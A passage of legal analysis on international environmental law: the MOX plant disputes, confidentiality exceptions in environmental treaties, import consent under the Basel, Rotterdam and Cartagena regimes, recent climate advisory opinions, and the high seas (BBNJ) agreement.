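Article 9 requires governments to provide available information on the state of the sea, on activities or measures "adversely affecting or likely to affect it", and on those introduced under the convention. They may refuse on several grounds, including commercial confidentiality. Britain argued that it only had to set up a domestic system for handling requests, that Article 9 did not cover the missing figures, and that the figures were confidential in any case. At the October 2002 hearings, the two sides agreed to leave confidentiality for a later hearing,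 to be held only if Britain lost on both other points.

Britain lost on the first point by two votes to one. A state must therefore release the information that article 9 covers, and having a freedom of information law is not enough. But Britain won on the second point, also by two votes to one, so the hearing on confidentiality never took place.

The majority, Michael Reisman and Lord Mustill, emphasised that article 9 is not a general freedom of information law. Ireland had argued that there would be no discharges without the Arthur D. Little report. The majority objected that, on this reasoning, anything that helped an activity to happen would count as part of it, however remote the connection. The objection is fair, but their conclusion was odd. They held that Ireland had not shown that the missing items were information on the state of the sea or, even if they were, that they were likely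 to affect it adversely. Since a sales forecast cannot itself pollute the sea, the majority should have asked whether the plant might harm the sea and whether the forecast was information about the plant.

Gavan Griffith made much the same criticism in his dissent. He would have treated both reports as covered, because Britain had used them to decide whether the plant's benefits justified its discharges. He would then have required Britain to defend the deletions at a further hearing. This approach is better because it makes the government justify its secrecy. Under the majority's approach, Britain could withhold the information about the plant's economic benefits without showing that releasing it would harm BNFL.

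Griffith also thought the precautionary principle required Britain to prove that the plant would not harm the sea. That part of the dissent looks weaker now, because the International Court of Justice, in the later pulp mills case, refused to shift the burden of proof in this way.

The result might be different today. The Aarhus Convention defines environmental information to include cost-benefit analyses used in environmental decisions. The majority would not apply it because neither state had ratified it, though they accepted that Ireland's claim might arguably have succeeded under some of the newer texts. Britain ratified the convention in 2005 and Ireland in 2012, so a tribunal hearing a similar request would now probably go on to consider whether the information was confidential.

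### The order to exchange information

Ireland's second arbitration, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, was much broader. According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), Ireland claimed that Britain had failed to assess the plant properly, refused to share information, and authorised the plant while the dispute over access was pending. Before the arbitrators were in place, Ireland asked the Tribunal, a permanent court in Hamburg, to suspend the authorisation and stop related shipments of radioactive material.

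The judges refused on 3 December 2001, as the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001) explains. They saw no urgent need to act in the short period before the arbitral tribunal was due to form, and noted Britain's assurance that the plant would cause no additional sea transports until the summer of 2002. But they called cooperation a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution and ordered the two states to consult at once in order to:

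- exchange further information about the plant's possible consequences for the Irish Sea
- monitor the risks or effects of its operation
- devise measures, as appropriate, to prevent pollution

Both governments had to report on their compliance by 17 December. Britain filed its report that day and sent Ireland a copy, according to Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament.

Ireland gained a binding right to information and talks without first having to prove that the plant would cause serious harm. However, the order covered consequences for the sea and did not mention secrecy or the business case. The order also did not stop the plant, which began working with plutonium later that month.

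The arbitrators heard the case in June 2003 but soon suspended it. The European Commission was considering suing Ireland on the ground that only the EU Court of Justice could decide such a dispute between two member states. The arbitrators thought that continuing could produce two conflicting final rulings, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case, Order N° 3* (2003). Ireland then asked for confidential interim access to Sellafield's safety reports and to Britain's reassessments of the risks to the site since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The arbitrators did not order this, but they kept the 2001 order in force and recommended better cooperation.

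The Commission sued, and in May 2006 the EU court held that Ireland had broken EU law by taking the dispute to arbitration. It also faulted Ireland, whose own suit alleged a failure to cooperate, for not informing and consulting the EU institutions first. Ireland withdrew its claim in February 2007, and the arbitration formally ended in June 2008, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *MOX Plant Arbitral Tribunal Issues Order No. 6 Terminating Proceedings* (2008) records.

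The plant was a commercial failure. BNFL had planned to make 120 tonnes of fuel a year, but the plant produced only about five tonnes in its first five years. In August 2011 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that by then owned Sellafield, announced that the plant would close because it had lost its Japanese orders as a result of the Fukushima accident.

The plant's production was far below plan for years before Fukushima, which nobody could have predicted in 2001. Ireland's list included both capacity and the time needed to reach it. Ireland's experts might not have spotted the problem, but the forecasts deserved a sceptical outside check.

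### The exception clauses compared

Most treaties on prior notice and environmental information let states keep some things secret, but the exceptions vary a lot.

| Clause | What a state may withhold | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 articles, article 14 | Information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or concerning intellectual property | As much information as possible, in good faith |
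| Watercourses Convention, article 31 | Information vital to national defence or security | As much information as possible, in good faith |
| Espoo Convention, article 2(8) | Information that national rules protect because its release would harm industrial and commercial secrecy or national security | Nothing further under this clause |
| OSPAR Convention, article 9(3) | Information whose release affects a listed interest, such as public security or commercial confidentiality | Reasons for the refusal |
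| Aarhus Convention, article 4 | Information whose release would adversely affect a listed interest | Reasons, the rest of the document, and relevant data on emissions even if they are commercially confidential |

Article 31 of the Watercourses Convention is the narrowest of these exceptions because it does not cover commercial secrets. A state planning a dam could refuse to reveal how soldiers would guard it, but could not refuse to explain how the gates work merely because the manufacturer wants to keep the design from competitors.

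The word "vital" in Article 14 limits the exceptions for security and industrial secrets, but not the one for intellectual property. The International Law Commission describes that exception as narrow, so it cannot cover every copyrighted document. Read literally, though, it would let A withhold the whole safety study of the chlorine plant, since almost any engineering report is copyrighted. A sensible reading would let A withhold such material only where sending it to B would damage the owner's rights.

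The Commission also ties the exception to the articles on notification, exchange of information and informing the public, but not to the separate duty to warn of an emergency. If a tank fails, A cannot delay telling B what has escaped on the ground that the supplier regards the tank's contents as a trade secret.

The Espoo clause protects the state of origin most, because it relies on that state's own law and does not require the state to provide as much information as possible.

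### Who decides what is secret

The state of origin makes the first decision about what to disclose, usually under its own law. In the MOX case, Britain owned the company and wanted to approve its plant. The British government also made the final decision, with help from outside consultants, on which of the company's figures the public could see.

However, the clauses in the table do not make that decision final. None of them lets a state withhold whatever it *considers* vital, as some other treaties do, and even that wording leaves room for review. In 2008 the International Court of Justice ruled on a treaty that let France refuse to send Djibouti a criminal file if it considered that doing so would harm France's essential interests. The court held that France still had to act in good faith, and that it had breached the treaty by refusing without giving reasons. A court could therefore ask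 A why the wind data for a chlorine plant are vital to its security.

Getting the document itself is harder. In the Corfu Channel case, the court asked Britain for certain naval orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the judges drew no adverse conclusion. If a state can refuse even a court without consequence, an affected state has little leverage to obtain such documents. At the least, a court should not let a state rely on a fact that it refuses to disclose to anyone.

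### The minimum that A must disclose

According to the International Law Commission, "as much information as possible" includes a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the harm. For the chlorine plant, A would have to tell B that a ruptured tank could release a gas cloud and kill up to 3,000 people in the town. A could probably withhold the positions of its guards and the details of an unusual production process.

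This information is enough for B to plan an evacuation, but not to check whether the chance of a rupture is really 1 in 50,000. The Commission's examples should therefore be treated as a minimum. A must give more whenever it can without revealing the secret, and consultation would be pointless if B knew too little to suggest a safer design.

Commercial figures also matter, because the economic viability of the activity is one of the six factors in article 10. If A says that an inland site would make the plant unprofitable, B cannot answer without seeing the costs. A should then either let someone check the figures or stop relying on them.

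### Ways to share a secret safely

The simplest method is a summary that explains each deletion, as PA's boxes did. A summary can also give a limit instead of an exact number. If A will not reveal how much chlorine it stores, it can promise that no tank will ever hold more than 60 tonnes, and B can calculate the worst possible gas cloud from that limit. Limits work well for estimating the size of an accident, but less well for estimating its probability, which depends on details such as the quality of the valves.

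Confidential review gives the affected state more information. According to the award published by the United Nations, the arbitrators let Ireland's independent lawyers read the complete PA and Arthur D. Little reports. The lawyers had to sign confidentiality undertakings and read the reports in the offices of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They could take notes but not copy them, and had to hand them in for destruction after the hearing.

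Ireland also requested access for Gordon MacKerron, its expert witness on the economic case, but the arbitrators did not grant it at that stage, so the lawyers could read the figures but could not show them to the person best able to explain them. It would be better to admit at least one expert under the same undertakings. This arrangement suits commercial secrets particularly well because the harm comes mainly from competitors learning them, and Ireland had no nuclear industry that could have used BNFL's prices.

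Security secrets are more difficult to share because a list of a plant's weak points could help an attacker, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. The OSPAR Convention addresses this risk by letting states refuse disclosure that would make environmental damage more likely. The best solution may be a neutral expert who reads the full study and tells the affected state only whether the study's conclusions are sound.

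But the expert must be free to question the assumptions. The European Commission's favourable opinion on the MOX plant covered only accidents of the type and size that Britain had included in its data, so it could not reassure anyone who feared a worse accident.

Existing treaties provide some of what is needed. An inquiry commission under the Espoo Convention can receive documents in confidence, and the states must give it all relevant information. A fact-finding commission under the Watercourses Convention can ask for information and inspect a plant. But article 31 applies to the whole of that convention, so a state can still withhold anything vital to its defence or security from the neutral commission.

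## Import consent for waste, chemicals and modified organisms

International law lets a state refuse imports of hazardous waste, certain chemicals and living modified organisms, and the exporting government must respect the refusal. Lawyers call this prior informed consent. A state usually has no such power over a neighbour's project, even if it distrusts the neighbour's safety study. The Lac Lanoux arbitrators refused Spain a veto over French works but accepted that states could create one by a clear rule, and three treaties do so for imports.

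### A load of sludge under the Basel Convention

In 1988 Nigerian officials found thousands of drums of Italian toxic waste in a yard in the port town of Koko. The next year governments adopted the Basel Convention, which controls the movement of waste across borders.

Suppose the company behind A's chlorine plant also has 200 tonnes of mercury-contaminated sludge from an older works, and a firm in B offers to treat it. The lorries would pass through a third state, C. B can refuse to import the sludge, even though it has no veto over the chlorine plant.

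InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2025) sets out the procedure for exporting hazardous waste. If the importing state has banned such imports and told the other parties, the exporting state must forbid the export. Otherwise it may allow the export only on certain grounds, such as that it cannot treat the waste properly itself or that recyclers in the importing state need it as a raw material. The exporting state, or the company acting through that state's authorities, then notifies the importing and transit states in writing and describes the effects on health and the environment. The notice must be in a language acceptable to the importing state. Lithuania had no such rule to rely on when Belarus sent it a badly translated report under the Espoo Convention.

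B can consent, attach conditions, refuse or ask for more information. It has no deadline and does not have to give reasons. The lorries may not leave until B has consented in writing and confirmed that the company and the treatment firm have a contract for environmentally sound treatment. B can therefore block the shipment by not answering. C has 60 days to respond, and its silence also blocks the shipment unless it has waived written consent in advance. For regular shipments of the same waste along the same route, B and C can each give a single consent covering up to 12 months.

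Even with B's consent, A must forbid the export if it has reason to believe that the firm would dump the sludge instead of treating it. A cannot transfer its responsibility for sound treatment to B. Everyone who takes charge of the load must sign a movement document, and the firm must report when the sludge arrives and when it has finished treating it.

If the firm cannot carry out the contract, A must make sure the exporter takes the sludge back within 90 days, unless someone finds another safe way to dispose of it. If the exporter sent it without B's consent, or obtained consent by describing it as ordinary mud, the shipment is illegal traffic. A then has 30 days to have the sludge returned, and must bring it back itself if the exporter will not. If the importer is at fault, B must make sure the sludge is disposed of safely.

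An amendment in force since December 2019 goes further than a veto by requiring listed states, most of them wealthy, to prohibit all exports of hazardous waste to states outside the list. If A is on the list and has accepted the amendment, and B is not on the list, A may not send the sludge to B even if B wants it. This protects people in B from a government that would take dangerous waste for the money, but it also prevents an excellent treatment plant in an unlisted country from competing for work that is open to a mediocre plant in a listed one.

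### Electronic scrap and mislabelled containers

Exporters could once avoid the Basel Convention's consent procedure for broken electronics by classing them as non-hazardous, but since 1 January 2025 the convention has required consent for non-hazardous electronic waste as well. The 2019 ban on exports from wealthy states to poorer ones covers only hazardous waste, so a wealthy state may still send non-hazardous waste to a poorer one that agrees to take it.

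The new rule closes one loophole but still depends on the convention's definition of waste. That definition covers things that someone disposes of, intends to dispose of or must dispose of under national law, so an exporter can still falsely describe a container of dead laptops as second-hand goods for repair. The UN estimates that about 5.1 million tonnes of used and discarded electronics crossed borders in 2022, before the new rule took effect, roughly two-thirds of it outside official controls.

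In 2013 and 2014 a Canadian company sent the Philippines 103 containers falsely labelled as plastic for recycling. Customs officers found household rubbish in them, including used nappies. Household waste also needs consent under the convention, but Canada at first said that its own law gave it no power to make the company take the containers back. This was a poor answer, because the convention requires the exporting state to act itself if necessary. Canada brought back the last 69 containers in 2019, after about five years rather than the 30 days set by the convention, and only after the Philippines had recalled its ambassador.

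### Standing answers under the Rotterdam Convention

Companies trade pesticides and industrial chemicals constantly, and many countries want them, so asking for consent to every shipment would be impractical. Under the Rotterdam Convention, each state instead gives one standing answer for each listed chemical on whether to allow imports.

The prior informed consent procedure for hazardous chemicals began as a voluntary exchange of information in the mid-1980s. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (2005) explains that countries without the means to monitor chemical imports were particularly vulnerable. According to an edition of the Rotterdam Convention, governments adopted the treaty in September 1998, it took effect in February 2004, and the first conference added fourteen chemicals to the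 list.

A chemical can qualify for listing if states in two different regions have banned or severely restricted it. The route is easier for pesticides that cause harm under local conditions, for instance because farm workers have no protective clothing. One developing country can propose such a pesticide, according to SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme. Chad used this route for fenthion, which people there sprayed on flocks of crop-eating birds. A committee of experts reviews each proposal and drafts a guidance document, and the conference of all the parties decides whether to list the chemical.

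Once a chemical is on the list, each state has nine months from the dispatch of the guidance document to send a final or interim response, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Database of Import Responses*. A final response can accept imports of the chemical, refuse them or accept them on conditions. Exporting states must make their companies comply with these responses. A state that joins later must send responses for every listed chemical by the day the treaty takes effect for that state.

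If B does not answer, exporting states must hold back the chemical for a year, starting six months after the secretariat reports B's silence. They may still allow exports if B has registered the chemical, has used or imported it before without banning it, or gives express consent. The rule therefore protects B mainly against chemicals new to it. The exceptions keep farmers from losing a familiar product because an official missed a deadline, but they leave little protection for a country that has used a dangerous pesticide for years and lacks the staff to review it.

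If B refuses a chemical, it must also refuse it from every other country and stop its own factories from making it for the home market. Any conditions B sets must apply equally to all imports and to domestic production for home use. B therefore cannot use a health warning to protect a domestic pesticide maker from foreign competition. Under the 2001 articles, the standards that an affected state applies to its own industry are only one of six factors to weigh. The Rotterdam rule is stricter, which seems fair because B can veto imports. But it leaves a gap, because B's factories may still make the chemical for export.

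### The blocked listing of chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the only form of asbestos still in wide commercial use. The other five forms are on the Rotterdam list. The expert committee recommended adding chrysotile two decades ago, but the parties can amend the list only by consensus, and a few governments have blocked the addition at successive conferences since 2006. Russia and Kazakhstan, which mine chrysotile, have been among them. The latest conference, in 2025, added the pesticides fenthion and carbosulfan but again failed to agree on chrysotile.

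Listing chrysotile would only require importing states to decide whether they want it, and would not ban the trade. Opponents argue that workers can use chrysotile safely under controls and that listing would damage a lawful trade, but a government that believed in safe use could still agree to imports. The committee had already found that chrysotile met the treaty's criteria, so the opponents are in effect using the consensus rule to keep other countries from being asked whether they want it.

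Importing states can still ban chrysotile under their own law, and many have. Without a listing, they do not get the guidance document or the exporting state's help in enforcing a refusal. The treaty requires notice when a state exports an unlisted chemical that it has banned at home, but this does not cover exports from Russia, which still allows chrysotile.

The Rotterdam list has kept growing despite the consensus rule. The UK government's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (2024) records additions at all seven conferences from 2011 to 2023. The rule mainly protects products whose exporters are determined to keep them off the list, and these may be the ones importers most need to hear about. The Basel Convention lets three-quarters of the parties voting amend its annexes if all efforts at consensus fail. A similar rule would suit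 the Rotterdam list, since a state that lost the vote could still consent to its own imports.

### Modified organisms under the Cartagena Protocol

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) covers living modified organisms, meaning living things with a new combination of genetic material made through modern biotechnology. Its consent procedure, called advance informed agreement, applies before the first deliberate shipment of such an organism for release into the importing state's environment.

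Suppose a company in country A wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed to farmers in country B, and its notice reaches B's authority on 1 January. B should acknowledge the notice within 90 days, by 1 April, and say whether it will follow the Protocol's procedure or its own rules, which must be consistent with the Protocol. Under the Protocol's procedure, B then has until 28 September, 270 days after the notice arrived, to approve the seed, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Days spent waiting for that information don't count towards the 270. B must give reasons unless it consents unconditionally, and it can change its decision later if new scientific evidence appears.

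Silence does not count as consent at either stage, so the seed cannot be imported if B never replies. The one exception is that B can state, when it acknowledges the notice, that the shipment may proceed without written consent once at least 90 days have passed.

B must base its decision on a scientifically sound risk assessment, but it can make the company carry out the assessment and pay for it. This reverses the position in the pulp mills case, where Uruguay decided what to study and Argentina had to prove its claims of harm. B may also act when the evidence is incomplete. If nobody has studied how the maize would affect wild relatives that grow only in B, B can refuse the seed to avoid possible harm. It must still identify a possible harm, since dislike of the technology alone does not satisfy the Protocol.

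Much of the trade falls outside this procedure. For grain meant for food, animal feed or processing, a state that approves a crop for domestic use need only inform the others through an online clearing house within 15 days of its decision. Importing states can then restrict the grain under their own laws. This separate treatment is based on the assumption that people will not plant the grain, which is doubtful where farmers can buy whole maize kernels cheaply at a market.

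Several large exporters, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, have never joined the Protocol. Those three challenged the European Union's slow approvals at the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 a panel found that the EU had caused undue delay. The panel declined to take the Protocol into account because the complainants were not parties to it. An importing state's right to stay silent may therefore be less secure under trade law than it appears in the Protocol.

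| | Basel | Rotterdam | Cartagena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs consent | Hazardous waste and some other waste | Listed chemicals | Modified organisms for release |
| How often | Each shipment, or up to a year of regular ones | One standing answer per chemical | Before the first shipment |
| Time to answer | No deadline for the importing state | Nine months | 270 days, which the importing state can extend |
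| Effect of silence | No shipment | Exports stop for a year, with exceptions | No shipment, unless the importing state chose otherwise |
| Restrictions on the importing state's own producers | No matching duty | The same ban or conditions | No matching duty |

### Offices that nobody has named

Consent also requires an official who can receive and assess notices. By June 2026, 135 parties to the Cartagena Protocol (78 per cent) had submitted their latest national report, 119 of them on time, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). Thirteen parties had not given details of an authority to handle notices. Twenty-five parties, including Brazil, one of the largest growers of modified crops, had named no contact point for warnings about organisms that accidentally spread across a border.

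The committee also found only limited progress in getting the remaining countries to adopt biosafety laws, a more worrying problem than late reports. An earlier decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity noted that almost all parties had permanent biosafety staff, but without a law, staff may have no clear power to fine an importer or seize a shipment. The rule on silence gives such countries some protection if the exporting state enforces it.

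Governments also disagree about how to assess newer modified organisms, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported divisions at preparatory talks in 2025. Third World Network, a campaign group, argues that some of these organisms could spread uncontrollably and that assessment methods were designed largely for crops. It wants more voluntary guidance. The parties nevertheless adopted a decision on risk assessment in Yerevan in October 2026, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

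### Why imports are different

B can refuse the sludge but not the chlorine plant, and the size of the danger does not explain the difference. A ruptured tank at the plant could kill 3,000 people in B, whereas 200 tonnes of sludge at a treatment works almost certainly could not.

Imports require consent partly because an import is a discrete object. Officials can describe a shipment of sludge on a form, weigh it and send it back, which they cannot do with a gas cloud. This makes consent practical, but it cannot be the whole reason, because the Cartagena Protocol treats the same organism differently depending on how it crosses the border. If a company in State A wants to sell modified fish for release into State B's lakes, B can refuse them. If the same fish escape from a farm in A and are likely to do significant harm in B, A must notify and consult B. A must also take measures to prevent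 such escapes, but does not need B's consent to run the farm.

An import also has an identifiable recipient, but this does not fully explain why imports require consent when other hazardous activities do not. Fallout from a reactor might reach a dozen countries, and requiring all of them to agree would stop most reactors. But the chlorine plant mainly threatens one town in state B, and Spain was the only foreign state downstream of Lake Lanoux, yet neither state has a veto. The treaties also differ on whether states other than the final recipient must consent. The Basel Convention normally requires consent from transit states, while the Cartagena Protocol exempts transit from its consent procedure.

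Control of the border probably better explains why exporting states accepted these rules. An importing state could already turn goods away at customs, so the exporting state gave up little by promising to respect a refusal. The importing state gained help in stopping the goods before they left, which matters most to countries with few inspectors. But border control is a weak justification for the rules. A state can at least try to stop a lorry carrying sludge, but it cannot stop chlorine gas from a plant across the border, so it arguably needs a say over the plant more than over the sludge. A physical border also matters less for things people can use from abroad without a shipment, possibly including AI models.

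The best reason for requiring B's consent to imports is that a refusal leaves A largely free to decide what happens on its own territory. A can still treat the sludge at home or ask another state to take it, whereas a veto over the chlorine plant would prevent A from building it there. This also explains why B's consent is required for fish that a company sells to B but not for fish that escape, since a consent rule for escapes would let B decide whether A may have fish farms. The reason is consistent with the Lac Lanoux award, which allowed France to build on its own soil, because import consent likewise lets B control what people bring onto its territory.

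This freedom is limited, because if every state refuses the sludge and A has nowhere to treat it, the company may have to change its process or close the works. That pressure fits the aims of the Basel Convention, which separately requires each state to minimise the hazardous waste it produces, taking social, technological and economic aspects into account.

Routine pollution is the hardest case for this reasoning. The company needs B's consent to send it mercury in barrels, but customary law does not require consent to discharge mercury into a river that flows into B, although the mercury enters B just as surely. B must instead rely on A's duty to prevent significant harm, and may have to prove that harm in a court that has jurisdiction only if A agrees. This difference is hard to justify to someone who drinks the water. But requiring consent for discharges would give B control over how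 A runs its factories, so a treaty that sets the same strict limit for both states would be better.

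## Climate, the high seas and harm to all states

The duties to assess, notify and consult work well when one project causes harm along one path to a few neighbours that the state of origin can identify, as when mercury in a river reaches the country downstream. Carbon dioxide from a chimney, however, mixes into the whole atmosphere and warms every country slightly. Between May 2024 and July 2025, three international courts considered how these duties apply to harm that has millions of sources and reaches everyone. Since January 2026, a new treaty has also applied a version of them to the high seas, which belong to no state.

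### Twenty oil fields and no neighbour

Suppose State A plans to license twenty offshore oil fields, and burning the oil from each would release 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over the field's life. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. One field would add about an eighth of one per cent to a single year's emissions, and A can truthfully say that nobody could trace a particular flood abroad to that field. Together the twenty fields would add a billion tonnes, or 2.5 per cent of a year's emissions, but assessing each field separately would miss this total.

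The duty to notify is no easier to apply. Under the 2001 articles, state A might have to notify every other state and hold more than 190 separate consultations about the same oil. The Espoo Convention avoids this problem by excluding effects that are exclusively global.

### The Law of the Sea Tribunal and the Inter-American Court

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS, 2024) gave the first international advisory opinion on climate change, at the request of a group of small island states. It treated greenhouse gas emissions as a source of marine pollution, which brought them under article 206 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under that article, a state that has reasonable grounds for believing that a planned activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the sea must assess the effects as far as practicable and report the results.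 The duty covers public and private activities, on land and at sea. The state has some discretion in judging the risk, but it must base its judgment on facts and science, and the precautionary approach may limit its discretion further.

The opinion is slightly inconsistent on cumulative effects. In its reasoning, the Tribunal wrote only that article 206 "does not preclude" an assessment from covering them, which seems to leave the choice to A. Its conclusion goes further and requires an assessment of any planned activity that may cause such harm through emissions, "including cumulative effects". None of the oil fields would do significant harm alone, so they probably need an assessment only under the wording of the conclusion.

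Under Article 205, State A can publish its report or send it to a competent international organisation, which should make it available to all states, so A does not have to work out which states will suffer most. But neither article requires A to give other states time to comment before it decides, or to answer them.

The Tribunal dealt with consultation separately, as part of the duty to cooperate. States must consult in good faith and make a substantial effort to agree on common rules and standards for limiting emissions, and joining the Paris Agreement does not end this duty. The duty applies to A, but the Tribunal did not require A to discuss its twenty fields with other states.

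The Inter-American Court of Human Rights focused more on what governments owe to people. Its opinion OC-32/25 covers public participation in climate decisions, access to information about climate risks and effective remedies in court, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Bilateral Notification and Consultation* (2026). The court also expects states to consider climate effects when they assess a project. It had already held in 2017 that states must notify and consult any other state their activities might significantly harm.

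In the Völkerrechtsblog article, law student Advitiya Pathak argues that a government cannot genuinely consult other states if it has not first consulted its own public. This goes a little too far. A government could listen seriously to small island states about an oil policy it never put to its own citizens, though it would still have breached its duty to those citizens.

### What the International Court of Justice requires of an assessment

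In its July 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that the risk to the climate comes from the sum of all emissions and not from any particular activity. It held that states still have a duty of prevention, and that each state must assess the possible cumulative effects of its own acts and of the activities planned under its jurisdiction.

A state may reasonably do this through general procedures that cover many kinds of activity, so A could study its whole licensing round at once. But the court also considered it important that all states require separate assessments for particularly significant sources of emissions. It gave no figure for "particularly significant". A separate study is useful partly because it may reveal ways to reduce a project's emissions that a general one would miss.

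In its advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice wrote that general procedures "do not exclude" a need to assess specific climate effects at project level, and gave downstream effects as an example. IISD's *What Does the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) probably overstates this when it says the court ruled that assessments of fossil fuel projects must include the emissions from burning the fuel. Such a requirement would still be sensible, because most of the carbon dioxide from an oil field comes from burning the oil, and a study of the drilling alone would leave out most of the harm.

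### Paragraph 299

The court dealt with notice and consultation in paragraph 299. The first two sentences largely restate the older law, under which the duty arises "sometimes" and only for planned activities. In the third sentence, which is new, the court considered notice and consultation "particularly warranted" when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to address harm to the climate. It gave two examples: carrying out policy changes on the exploitation of resources linked to emissions, and sharing information that states need to cooperate.

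On this wording, A's activity can call for notice because it affects what all states are trying to do together, even if A cannot name a particular state that it threatens. The first example also suggests that "activity" can mean more than a physical project. But "warranted" is weaker than "required", and the court did not specify whom A should notify or how long A should wait. The court also referred to the "implementation" of policy changes, which might let A give notice only after settling the policy, as Poland's neighbours experienced with its nuclear programme.

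Lawyers disagree about how far the paragraph reaches. Völkerrechtsblog describes the main positions:

- Christina Voigt reads it narrowly, as a factor in judging whether a state has shown due diligence over single projects, especially those that extract or burn fossil fuels and may affect other states' plans to give them up.
- Harro van Asselt and a co-author, Rao, think that if the paragraph is read together with the duty to cooperate, it would give vulnerable states procedural rights in other countries' energy planning.
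- Pathak goes furthest and finds a standing duty to consult on fossil fuel policy, including licensing rounds, subsidies and any weakening of a national climate pledge.

The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the court's mention of policy changes. The broadest reading is hard to reconcile with the word "sometimes" and the requirement of a planned activity. Little state practice supports it either, because governments do not generally consult the rest of the world before they change a fuel subsidy. A position in between fits the text better. State A would owe notice of an identifiable decision large enough to affect collective efforts, such as licensing all twenty fields, but not of every adjustment to its energy policy.

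A could argue that it already gives notice through the Paris Agreement, whose members regularly publish their climate pledges. The court gave this argument some support, since it considered that full compliance in good faith with the climate treaties suggests substantial compliance with customary international law. But governments generally count emissions where the fuel is burned, so A could report everything the Paris Agreement asks for and barely mention the oil it exports. Paragraph 299 could add most in the case of these exports.

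A state outside the climate treaties has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with customary international law, unless it cooperates in a way equivalent to that of a treaty party. This matters for the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

### Who may complain

Argentina could complain about the pulp mills because Uruguay owed it notice. It is less obvious who may complain about the oil fields. The International Court of Justice concluded that all states have a common interest in protecting global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. A state therefore owes its duty to protect the climate from emissions to all other states (*erga omnes*), and any of them may complain of a breach. It owes its duties under a climate treaty to all the other parties.

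A state that has not been injured has fewer remedies. Suppose A licenses the fields without any assessment, and D, a landlocked country, brings a claim. D can ask for an order that A end the breach and for guarantees that A will not repeat it. It can also claim reparation, such as compensation, for the states or people who were harmed, but not for itself. Paragraph 443 of the court's opinion expressly includes reparation on behalf of others, although Völkerrechtsblog reports that the court left it out.

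D's claim would be easier in one respect than a claim for damages by an island that is losing its coast. The island would have to prove a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between A's breach and the lost land, while D could establish the breach without proving any damage. The court named failure to conduct impact assessments as one possible breach.

The court did not expressly decide whether a state also owes the duties of notice and consultation to all states. Jutta Brunnée, quoted by Völkerrechtsblog, thinks it must, and that it must owe "all harm prevention obligations" in the same way. This makes sense for the climate, because otherwise A could fail to notify anyone and no state would be able to object. As a general rule it would be too broad, because Peru could then bring a claim over A's failure to notify B about the chlorine plant. The court based its finding on the shared interest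 in global commons, which a gas cloud over one town does not affect.

A right to complain is also of limited use without a court that can hear the complaint. The International Court of Justice has accepted claims by states that were not injured, as when Belgium sued Senegal for failing to prosecute or extradite the former president of Chad for torture. But Belgium could rely on a treaty that gave the court jurisdiction, and the climate treaties do not oblige their members to accept a court's jurisdiction. The Convention on the Law of the Sea generally provides for binding settlement of disputes, which Ireland used in the MOX dispute, so a claim under article 206 may be more promising. National courts may also apply the opinions. IGSD (2026) cites a count of more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries, most of them in domestic courts.

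The International Law Commission decided on 30 July 2026 to study obligations owed to all states, and appointed Masahiko Asada as rapporteur. Asada had proposed the topic in *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law* because lawyers still disagree about which obligations qualify, how to identify them and what follows from a breach.

One open question is how obligations to all states relate to peremptory norms, which states cannot set aside by treaty. The Commission has concluded that every peremptory norm creates obligations to all states, but that many lawyers do not think every such obligation comes from a peremptory norm. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the Inter-American Court has recognised the prevention of environmental harm as a peremptory norm, while the International Court of Justice did not decide the question. The study could therefore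 clarify who may sue over a failure to give notice, although it cannot give any court jurisdiction.

### How the high seas agreement works

The BBNJ (biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction) Agreement covers the high seas and the seabed outside any country's control. These make up nearly two-thirds of the ocean, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026). The agreement took effect on 17 January 2026 with 83 parties, according to IISD. High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) reports that Germany, Canada and Australia were among those that brought the number to 100 that September.

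Suppose a company from A wants to anchor a large fish farm on the high seas, some way beyond B's waters. Part IV of the agreement sets out what A must do before and after authorising the farm.

| Stage | When it applies | What A must do | What others can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | The effects may be more than minor or transitory, or are poorly understood | Check whether a full assessment is necessary, and publish the information behind a decision that it is not | Any party has 40 days to register its views, and the scientific body may make recommendations |
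| Full assessment | A has reasonable grounds to believe that the farm may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes | Give public notice, publish a draft report, and consider and respond to substantive comments | All states and interested groups may comment, as may the scientific body |
| Decision | The assessment is complete | Take full account of it and publish the decision with its conditions | The conference of the parties may advise A if A asks |
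| Operation | The farm is running | Monitor the effects and publish reports | Any party or the scientific body may raise concerns about significant harm |

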